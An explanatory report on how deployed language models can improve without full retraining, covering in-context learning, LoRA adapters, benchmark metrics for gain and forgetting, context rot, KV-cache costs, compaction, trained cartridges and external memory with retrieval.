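# Continual Learning, Test-Time Training and External Memory: How Far Deployed AI Models Can Improve Without Retraining

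## What can change after a model is deployed, and how gains are measured

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to improve from its own experience while keeping the abilities it already had. In 1989, researchers showed that training a neural network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first (recounted in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark for AI agents; CLE Team, 2026). Interest has grown again because companies now run large language models (the programs behind products such as ChatGPT) as agents that work for days or weeks on one codebase or database. A standard language model learns nothing lasting from that work, because its developer trains it once, at great expense, and then runs it unchanged for everybody. The abstract of the *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* at NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, describes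 today's leading models as "frozen at deployment".

People have nonetheless found several ways to improve a deployed model's performance, either by changing the model slightly or by changing only the system around it.

### Weights, tokens and the training cycle

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights determine how it responds to a given input. They are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections inside the network. *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, in the Hindustan Times, gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples. A small model such as Qwen3.5-9B has about nine billion weights.

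Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text and measures how badly it predicts each next token. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write the usual measure, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next. A gradient step works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and then moves each weight a tiny way in that direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, with $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

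Pre-training repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, the developer takes further gradient steps on smaller and more carefully chosen material, either example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or the model's own attempts, with rewards for the good ones (reinforcement learning). The gradient steps normally stop when the model is deployed.

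From that point, only the input changes: instructions, conversation, documents and tool output. The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. A model given three worked examples in its context will often do better on a fourth problem of the same kind, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

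A gradient step also need not change the whole model. A low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a model while keeping the original weights fixed. It represents the change to a large table of weights $W$ as the product of two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter needs one table of 4,000 by 32 and another of 32 by 4,000, which together hold 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

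### Places to keep experience

The response of a fixed architecture depends on two things, its weights and its context, and so, as Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, experience has two routes by which to influence later behaviour. The CLE Team's notation makes room for everything stored outside the model as well. If $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ is whatever the system keeps outside them, and $e_n$ is the new experience, then learning is an update rule $U_n$:

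$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

For a fixed-weight model $\theta$ never changes and all the learning happens in $s$. In practice there are five places to put experience.

| Place | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text that the model receives | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits |
| External memory | Notes, past cases or skills in a store outside the model | As long as the store exists, though an item has an effect only when it enters the context |
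| Scaffold | The prompts, tools and code that turn the model into an agent | Until somebody, or the agent, edits them again |
| Temporary weights | Some weights, or an adapter, during work on one input | Usually until that problem or session ends |
| Lasting weights | Some weights, or an adapter, which the operator keeps | Through all later use, including work unrelated to the update |

Experience stored as text in the context can be used on the next task without training. But the context window is finite, so old and new experience must share it, and the model must process all of the text again or use storage to cache it. Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, but updating weights takes more computation, and an update that helps one task can hurt another.

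Some researchers therefore want a system that uses both routes in sequence. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose surrounding a core model with a small working memory and a large long-term memory. During use, the system stores experience in the long-term memory and retrieves it into the context. Occasionally, between periods of use, it replays the stored experience and trains the core model on it. This training is consolidation, the move from text or temporary weights into lasting weights. Because this is a position paper, it remains open how well the design would work.

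The update rule $U_n$ can also change. An agent that revises its own procedure for taking notes changes how it will learn in the future, and the CLE Team uses the term recursive self-improvement only for retained changes of this kind. The term does not cover an agent that keeps adding notes by the same fixed procedure.

### How much training counts as "retraining"

Whether a model has improved "without retraining" is a matter of degree. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as tool use, prompting methods and scaffolding. It converted each benefit into the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold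 one. These 2023 figures are estimates from published results. The review counts fine-tuning among its enhancements because it typically cost under 1% of the original training. But developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 1% of that is still millions.

In a low-compute example, Mirtaheri and colleagues train a rank-32 LoRA adapter on an agent's attempts at each task before it moves to the next one. As in a large training run, each update computes a loss and its gradient, then takes a step. The process differs in its scale, the source of its data, and the absence of a separate project that ends in a new model version. Continual fine-tuning, meaning repeated small updates that the operator keeps, is thus training by any ordinary definition. The term "retraining" is best reserved for another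 large, separate round of pre-training or post-training.

A model's weights can also change without a gradient step. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions of the second protocol, it submitted three edits. The best raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody had independently replicated the work when the article appeared. The result is a curiosity for now, but a definition of learning during use that mentions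 only gradient steps would exclude it.

### Facts, skills and extra computation

Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's database better in its second week than in its first. It may have stored a fact, such as that prices in the electronics tables are in cents and all the others are in dollars. It may have gained a skill, in which case it would also do better on an unfamiliar database. Or somebody may have let it run for longer on each question, or try sixteen answers and choose one. Such extra computation has produced a good part of the recent progress in "reasoning" models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer, but the gain on one question does not carry over to the next.

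*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a test that separates learning facts from learning skills. It uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The learner works through a stream of 200 puzzles that repeats 25 rules with new grids. The test penalises it for each wrong answer and each demonstration it requests. The researchers then freeze the learner and test it separately on new grids for the same 25 rules and on 100 new rules.

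The simplest learner in the study stores every demonstration it has paid for and reuses it at no cost when the same rule returns. This saved 37% of the cost on familiar rules with one model and 44% with another, but nothing on unfamiliar rules. A more sophisticated learner wrote and stored a program for each rule, which raised the savings on familiar rules to 65% and 81%. Unlike a stored answer, a program works on grids the learner has never seen, yet the savings on unfamiliar rules were 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Lenton and colleagues call savings on familiar rules memorization and savings on unfamiliar rules generalization. A high score on one is poor evidence about the other.

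Gains from extra computation are harder to exclude from a measurement. The *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents 120 professional tasks of five levels each. In one setting, agents get one submission per level. In the other, agents that fail a level receive feedback and can submit a second time. The median system completed 5.3 percentage points more levels in the second setting. Some of that gain may come from learning from the feedback, and some from having a second attempt. Separating the two effects would require a run that allows a second attempt without feedback.

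### Gain over a stateless baseline

A high score does not show that a system has learned anything, because the model may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice on the same sequence of problems. In the stateful run it carries its experience from one problem to the next. In the stateless run it starts each problem afresh. The gain on problem $t$ is the difference in reward,

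$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

and whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system enters both terms and cancels. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the room that was left for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

If the maximum score is 1, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, which is a normalised gain of 25%.

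Real systems can rank differently on reward and on gain. Asawa and colleagues gave two models the same notepad, which each model updated as it worked. GPT-5.4 finished with the higher normalised reward, 8.0% against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both measured from a common reference point). Sonnet started lower but improved more, with a normalised gain of 18.2% against 7.8%.

Gain can also be misleading. On the database task in that benchmark, the stateless system's reward often fell to zero while the stateful system's stayed above a minimum level, so much of the gain came from the baseline's failures. Dividing gain by the remaining room for improvement can also exaggerate the progress of a system that had little left to improve. Lenton and colleagues give the example of a learner that cuts its use of the feedback budget from 2% to 1%, which halves its use but saves one percentage point of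 the budget. Both the relative and the absolute reduction are useful to know.

The order of scoring also matters, because if an agent practises on a task before it is scored, the score partly reflects recall of that task. Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore score each task before the agent learns from it. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, makes 16 parallel attempts at a new task, and its score is the share that succeed. Those attempts enter the context or update the adapter only after scoring. Later rounds on the same task add experience but do not count towards the score. Across 109 tasks in four environments, each run in five random orders, the stateless agent succeeded 28.8% of the time and the best method that only kept past attempts in context succeeded 49.4% of the time, a gain of 20.6 points. Since every task was new to the agent when it was scored, the gain has to come from what the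 agent learned from earlier tasks in the same environment.

### Backward and forward transfer

For systems that train in stages there is an older pair of measures, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks that the model has not yet trained on. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training stage $i$, let $b_j$ be the score on task $j$ before any of this training, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Then

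$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right) \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

Take a model that trains first on task A and then on task B, with these invented scores:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 30 |
| After stage one (training on A) | 60 | 36 |
| After stage two (training on B) | 45 | 70 |

Backward transfer is A's final score minus its score just after training on A, or 45 − 60 = −15. Forward transfer is B's score just before training on B minus its score at the start, or 36 − 30 = +6. So training on A helped a little with B, and training on B then erased 15 of the 40 points the model had gained on A. A large negative backward transfer is called catastrophic forgetting.

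Forward transfer depends on the baseline $b$, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took from a network with random weights. A pretrained language model already scores well above that on most tasks, so its base score (30 in the example) is the fair baseline. Otherwise, all the benefit of pre-training would be counted as transfer. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer differently, as the score on a task just after training on it minus the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. If the separate model reached 72 on task B, forward transfer would be 70 − 72 = −2 by this definition, even though it is positive by the first.

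*Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a real table of this kind for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, trained on five tasks in succession. The model scored 75.55% on the first task, a medical one, right after training on it, and 45.67% after training on the other four. Applying the formula to the whole table gives a backward transfer of about −26.6 points. On the second task, navigation, the score fell from 77.92% to 56.03%, then to 7.05% after training on puzzles, and rose to 19.11% after training on finance. Backward transfer uses only the first and last of those scores, so it doesn't show the low point or the partial recovery. The table gives no scores for tasks the model had not yet trained on, so readers can't compute forward transfer from it.

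An agent that keeps notes has no training stages, but its gains can be split in a similar way. Asawa and colleagues change the conditions partway through a task, for instance by renaming the tables of a database. They use the gain on the first problem after a change to measure how well old experience carries over, and the gain on later problems to measure how fast the system adapts to the new conditions.

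### Why the question matters

Developers and governments test a model before its release and use the results to decide who may have it and with what safeguards. If the weights determine nearly everything the model will ever do, those results stay roughly valid, and a downloaded or stolen copy remains about as useful as it was when it was copied. If a system keeps improving in use, the tests describe a starting point, and its later abilities depend on who runs it, for how long and on what work. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that many different actors could enhance a frontier model after training, which would make the enhancements hard to govern. Their review covered improvements that people make to a model, mostly once. Improvements that a model accumulates by working would add to these, and it matters a great deal whether such gains level off after a few dozen tasks or keep growing.

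## Accumulating experience in the context window

The simplest way to give a deployed model experience is to leave its past work in the context window, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did with their context-only agent. The experience takes effect on the next token the model writes. But every token kept takes up memory, and accuracy tends to fall as the context fills.

### How text in the context changes the output

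Nearly all current language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention. At each layer, the model multiplies its internal description of every token by three tables of weights. This gives three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and adds up the values in proportion to those shares. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, write the output for token $i$ as

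$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t=1}^{i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. Training fixes the three tables, but the keys and values also depend on the text. A new sentence in the context therefore gives the model new keys and values to draw on, and its later output changes although no weight has.

Suppose the context contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a question about the river's code. The query at the end closely matches the keys around the code, so most of the attention goes there and the model answers 4821. If the sentence had given another number, the same weights would have produced that number.

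Worked examples influence a model partly through similar copying. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps a model continue a pattern, but researchers have not settled how much of in-context learning it explains.

A model can also succeed at a task without learning its rule. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, some models often succeeded while showing almost no understanding of the rule. In one group of games, their success rate rose and fell with the odds of guessing correctly among the items they had already seen. This suggests copying, which would help only in the same game.

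### What each token costs in memory

A token's keys and values never depend on the tokens after it, so the model can compute them once and store them. This store is the KV cache (for key-value), and each token adds

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

to it, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Take a hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes for each number. Each token needs 245,760 bytes, so a million tokens need about 246 GB. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory.

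All of a provider's users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's history needs a cache of its own. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured what this does to a small model, LLaMA 8B, on a single H100. Its peak output in tokens per second fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. (They also give 84 GB for LLaMA 70B with a context of 128,000 tokens. The formula gives about half of that for a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, as Llama 3 70B has, so their figure is best taken as rough.)

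### Could a long context replace learning on the job?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that in-context learning might be enough for continual learning. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, a context window of 15 million tokens holds 500 days of it, which is long enough for most new employees to become competent.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analyzed a similar proposal and estimated a higher daily token count. It assumed that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. It rounded the total up to 100,000 a day, or about 35 million a year. Screenshots use far more tokens. An agent that records its screen at two images a second and 250 tokens an image uses 500 tokens a second.

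The table applies these rates to three window sizes. The last column uses the hypothetical model above.

| Context window | Text at 30,000 tokens a day | Text at 100,000 tokens a day | Screenshots, recorded without a break | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 days | 10 days | 33 minutes | 246 GB |
| 15 million tokens | 500 days | 150 days | 8 hours | 3.7 TB |
| 10 billion tokens | 900 years | 270 years | 8 months | 2,500 TB |

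So a window of 15 million tokens holds either 500 days of text or one working day of screen recording. The proposal depends heavily on whether text captures enough of a job. Epoch AI concedes that a text summary loses much of the tacit knowledge of how people do their tasks, and adds that 250 tokens may be too few for a screen full of text. Current models also struggle to learn from images. *MMCL-Bench* (2026), a set of 102 tasks in which models must learn a rule or procedure from visual material, traced their failures to perception as well as reasoning.

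Hardware is a smaller obstacle for text than for images. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 graphics processors, has about 14 TB of fast memory, so one agent's 3.7 TB would take up a quarter of a very expensive machine. The 2,500 TB for 10 billion tokens would fill well over 100 such racks. Epoch AI expects hardware and algorithms to improve and reports that context windows had been growing thirtyfold each year. It also notes that Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost.

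Even if enormous contexts were cheap, copies of an agent would not automatically share what they learned, just as employees do not share a memory. If a thousand copies work for a thousand customers, each copy's experience stays in its own context, and combining it all in one context would multiply the length by a thousand.

### Accuracy as the context fills

A model may also use a long context badly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gave this problem its usual name. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long contexts poorly. Its researchers hid a sentence in a text and asked 18 models about it, lengthening the surrounding text while keeping the sentence and question the same. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question was less similar to the hidden sentence, and when the researchers added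 similar sentences that did not answer the question, such as a tip from a college professor when the question was about a tip from a classmate.

Later models show the same tendency. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context, and all 26 did worse with the longer context. Many also made up answers more often when the documents did not contain the information. That rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. The size of the decline depends on the task. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), accuracy dropped markedly on HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several passages, but stayed fairly stable on SQuAD, where one passage is enough.

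Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that a long context does little harm by itself when a model looks up a fact, and that the damage comes from text that competes with the fact for attention. The attention formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the sentence with the answer has a raw weight (the exponential in the formula) of 1,000 and each of 32,000 unrelated tokens has a raw weight of 0.01. The unrelated tokens add up to 320, so the answer gets 1,000/1,320, or 76%, of the attention. Adding two rival sentences with a raw weight of 1,000 each would cut its share to 1,000/3,320, or 30%.

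To test this, Liu placed a sentence such as the one about the river among up to 32,000 tokens of filler. A model with 1.5 billion weights answered correctly at least 96% of the time at every length when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was sentences such as "The secret code of the … is …" for many different nouns. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. Over 126,473 trials on five models, the attention remaining on the correct sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length accounted for 2% to 8%.

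These results should be discounted somewhat, because the models in the main experiments had at most 3 billion weights, and because Liu measured attention without altering it, so the link may not be causal. The test is also partly unfair, because nothing in the text shows which of two codes for the river is right. A sensible reader would split the probability evenly between them, which would halve the probability of the correct code. But with one competing code in a context of 2,048 tokens, that probability fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, so ambiguity doesn't explain the whole loss.

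An agent's accumulated experience is full of this kind of competition. It may contain last month's prices beside this month's, or nine failed attempts at a query beside the one that worked. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in four large open models answering hard questions by search. As a search grew longer, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer while admitting they were unsure. They did so long before their windows of 200,000 tokens or more were full, and on questions the same model had solved in other runs. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, 53% of Qwen3.5-397B's runs and 58% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways. Searches of the same length failed more often when they contained more unproductive steps. Telling the agent to continue searching lowered the failure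 rate by less than half a percentage point.

### Learning new rules from the context

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar system of rules and then work within it, which is harder than finding a fact. The benchmark, from Tencent and Fudan University, is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, from Asawa and colleagues. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional fleet of drones. Each of the 1,899 tasks has a list of requirements, about 17 on average, and a model solves a task only if it meets all of them.

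GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the contexts, the success rate was under 1%, so the models learned something from them. They did worst, at about 11%, when they had to work out a rule from data or from a simulated environment instead of reading it.

The failures are mostly narrow. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. When it missed only one requirement, it was usually a local rule about form or procedure, such as a warning label that the manual prescribes. The user's question seldom contains any hint of such rules. Twelve methods for better retrieval, reflection or checking added less than one percentage point each.

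Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the rules in the context, write an answer using them, check it against the list and repair it. The success rate rose to 28.1%. When they shuffled the lists so that tasks received the wrong rules, the score fell below the starting point, and generic criticism with the same amount of computation gave no gain. The lists covered 94% of the requirements about local rules, so the model could usually state a rule when asked, even though it often failed to follow it unprompted.

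Everyday material is harder still. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested ten models on group chats, scattered notes and activity logs. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 19.3% (1.7% without the context). Scores on the original CL-bench fell as inputs grew longer, but on the everyday version several models that reasoned before answering showed no steady decline, and GPT-5.4 did best on contexts above 32,000 tokens. The most common error was misinterpreting the right information after reading it. Newer models may score higher on both tests, but a longer window alone would not correct that error.

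### Eviction, compaction and sub-agents

To keep an agent working after its context window fills up, a developer must remove something from the context. The crudest method is eviction, which deletes old material, usually long tool outputs. In compaction, the model writes a summary of its work so far when the context reaches a set length, then continues from the summary. An agent can also manage its own context by handing part of a task to a sub-agent, which works in a separate context and returns only its conclusion.

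Xia and colleagues compared these remedies on three sets of search questions, with five runs per method and at most 100 turns per run. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Delete all tool outputs except the last, at a set length | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Keep only the latest three turns in full | 60.1 | 59.9 |
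| The same, with a summary at a set length | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Summarise everything at a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Sub-agents | 64.9 | 57.5 |

All the remedies helped, but which one helped most depended on the model. Sub-agents gave Qwen its best result and GLM its smallest gain, probably because the main agent must decide when to delegate and what to ask for.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. On BrowseComp, Qwen made 22 tool calls per question when it kept everything in context and 58 when it summarised its context at a set length. The share of runs in which it gave up or answered unsurely fell from 53% to 2%, but 38% of runs ended with no answer. Xia and colleagues also let the plain agent try each question several times, discarded the attempts in which it gave up or was unsure, and chose among the rest. On question sets where the agent gave up or was unsure less often,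 this matched or beat the remedies for the same number of tool calls.

Each remedy also destroys information. Once the agent has deleted a tool's output, it has to run the tool again to get it back. A summary keeps what seemed important when the model wrote it, and may omit a detail that matters later. Liu's results suggest removing duplicates and settling contradictions before shortening anything. That is harder to automate than a length limit, because someone or something has to decide which of two conflicting notes is true.

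### Cartridges

Eyuboglu and colleagues train the KV cache itself. When users ask many questions about the same large body of text, such as a company's annual filing, the model would normally load all of the text each time. They replace the text with a much smaller trained cache, called a cartridge. The model's weights stay frozen, and the gradient steps change only the numbers in the cartridge.

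They begin by giving the cartridge room for a few hundred or a few thousand tokens and filling it with the keys and values of the first tokens of the text. The model then reads short chunks of the text, between 512 and 4,096 tokens each, and writes questions and answers about them. Finally, the researchers train the cartridge $Z$ on these conversations by minimising

$$\sum_{(x,\tilde c)}\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(F(\cdot \mid \tilde c, x_{1:i}) \,\Big\|\, F_Z(\cdot \mid x_{1:i})\Big)$$

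Here $F$ is the model's next-token probabilities with the chunk $\tilde c$ in its context, $F_Z$ is its probabilities with only the cartridge, and $x_{1:i}$ is the conversation so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Training pushes the model with the cartridge to answer as it would with the text in its context.

A cartridge trained only to predict the text could reproduce it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then did poorly on other kinds of question. When the training used the invented conversations, the model did as well on average as with the full text in its context, using 38.6 times less memory. A cartridge can also cover a text longer than the model's context window. LLaMA 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens, and the researchers trained a cartridge for it on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written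 sources. The model then translated about as well as it did with a hand-picked 60,000-token version of the book in its context.

Cartridges suit a fixed document better than a growing record of experience. Training one for a model with 8 billion weights took about half an hour on eight H100 chips, far more compute than reading the text requires. The training is worthwhile if the model will answer many questions about the document. An agent whose history grows every day would need to retrain its cartridge or add new ones. Adding may be possible, since the researchers joined pairs of separately trained cartridges and the model could answer questions that drew on both documents, but this doesn't show that a year of daily additions would work. The tests also used small models, with 3 and 8 billion weights.

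### When the session closes

When a session ends, the provider can delete the cache, and the next session begins with the same weights and an empty context. Any improvement in the model's answers during the session is lost, and it never extended to conversations with other users.

The provider or the user can still save the text. A million tokens take up about 4 MB as text and 246 GB in the hypothetical model's cache. Loading the transcript into a new session restores the whole experience, including its mistakes and contradictions, but the model must process it all again, and it takes up as much of the window as before. A saved cartridge is smaller and quicker to load, but it works only with the model it was trained on, because another model turns the same text into different keys and values. Plain text also works with the next model, so most systems that carry experience between sessions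 store it as text outside the model.

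## External memory: notes, retrieval and skill libraries

An agent with external memory copies only a few items from its store into the context window for each task, so the store can keep growing without filling the window. Much of this work goes back to two systems from 2023. In Reflexion, an agent wrote a critique of its failed attempt before trying again. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, built up a library of programs for the things it had learned to do.

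Commercial assistants now do a simple version of this. ChatGPT saves short facts about a user, such as a preference or a current project, and can draw on earlier conversations. Coding agents such as Claude Code keep project notes in text files and load them when a session starts. Several companies sell more elaborate memory systems, with mixed results. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of scaffold and memory on ten models, and an added memory system did not reliably beat the one built into the scaffold. Models also differed widely in how they used the same memory. After further training with these memories, the small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote richer notes and scored up to 11.8 points higher on a benchmark not used in that training, so some of the benefit of memory depends on skills in the weights.

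### Read, act, write

Take an agent that answers questions about a company's database.

1. The agent searches its store for notes that look relevant to the question and copies them into the context.
2. It queries the database and gives an answer.
3. It receives feedback, such as an error message, a user's correction or a bare verdict of right or wrong.
4. It compares the feedback with what it did and distils a lesson, for instance that prices in the electronics tables are in cents.
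5. It adds the lesson to the store, merges it with a similar note, or deletes a note that the lesson has made redundant.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, write this loop as

$$C_t = R(q_t, M_t) \qquad y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_t, C_t) \qquad r_t = \text{Eval}(y_t, q_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \text{Update}\big(M_t,\ E(q_t, y_t, r_t)\big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the task, $M_t$ is the memory, and the retrieval function $R$ picks the notes $C_t$. The model, with fixed weights $\theta$, produces an attempt $y_t$, which receives the score $r_t$. The function $E$ extracts a lesson from its three inputs. Only $M$ changes from one task to the next.

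The update step can merge and delete notes as well as add them. Wu and colleagues built an agent called U-Mem on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HotpotQA. It answered 52.4% of the questions correctly when it could add, merge and delete notes, and 49.2% when it could only add them. In the add-only version, near-duplicates took up places that different notes could have filled.

A system can also test a lesson before keeping it. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) stores skills as folders of instructions, prompts and code. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and picks the skill most responsible, and the system rewrites that skill's files. If the skill's success rate has dropped below a threshold, the system writes a new skill instead. It then tests the changed skill and restores the previous version if the test fails.

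### Choosing what to retrieve

Most systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists,

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}$$

and top-$k$ retrieval returns the $k$ notes with the highest values. Here is an invented example with lists of two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). The question is "What is the average price of headphones?" and its list is (0.8, 0.6). Every list has length 1, so the similarity is just the sum of the two products.

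| Note in the store | Its list | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics prices are in cents | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.960 |
| Office-product prices are in dollars | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.936 |
| The current electronics prices are in the new column prc_v2 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.800 |
| Reviews of musical instruments have separate year and month columns | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.600 |

With $k = 2$ the agent gets the first two notes. It correctly treats the prices as cents but reads them from the wrong column, because the note about office products resembles the question more than the note it needs does.

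Wu and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of each note's usefulness, $u$:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}(q,m) + \lambda\, u$$

To learn $u$, the system answers each training task twice, once with the retrieved notes and once without them as a stateless baseline for that task. The feedback is +1 if only the answer with notes is right, −1 if only the answer without them is right, and 0 if the notes made no difference. The system treats $u$ as uncertain and draws a random value from its likely range, so it occasionally tries new notes.

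They set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Suppose the note about the new column has a usefulness of 0.8 and the office note has −0.5. Their scores are then 0.9 × 0.800 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.800 and 0.9 × 0.936 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.792, so the right note is selected by a small margin. At this setting, usefulness mostly affects the choice when the similarity scores are close. Even so, accuracy on HotpotQA was 52.4% with the combined score and 47.8% with similarity alone.

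Retrieving more notes helps only up to a point. U-Mem's accuracy was 50.2% with one note from each of its two stores, 52.4% with three, 50.8% with five and 48.8% with ten. The extra notes probably distracted the model, as competing text did in Liu's experiments. But a short list often leaves out the right item. Zhou and colleagues tested retrieval on 140 invented requests, each with one correct skill. Keyword search ranked the correct skill first 32% of the time and a standard embedding model 54%. Training the embedding model to predict which skill would solve a task raised this to 60%, and put the correct skill among the first ten 90% of the time. But in complete tasks, the trained model raised the success rate only from 79% to 80%.

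### What to write down

Memory systems differ most in how far they compress experience before storing it. The examples in the table are invented for the database agent.

| What the agent stores | Example | A system that does this |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Every query and result from earlier questions | Replay of the full history |
| Reflection | "My answer was 100 times too high because I took cents for dollars" | Reflexion |
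| Worked case | An earlier question with the query that answered it | Memento |
| Playbook | A running list of tips, revised after every question | ACE |
| Strategy | "Check the unit of a price column before averaging it" | ReasoningBank |
| Executable skill | A script that finds the current price column and converts it to dollars | Memento-Skills |

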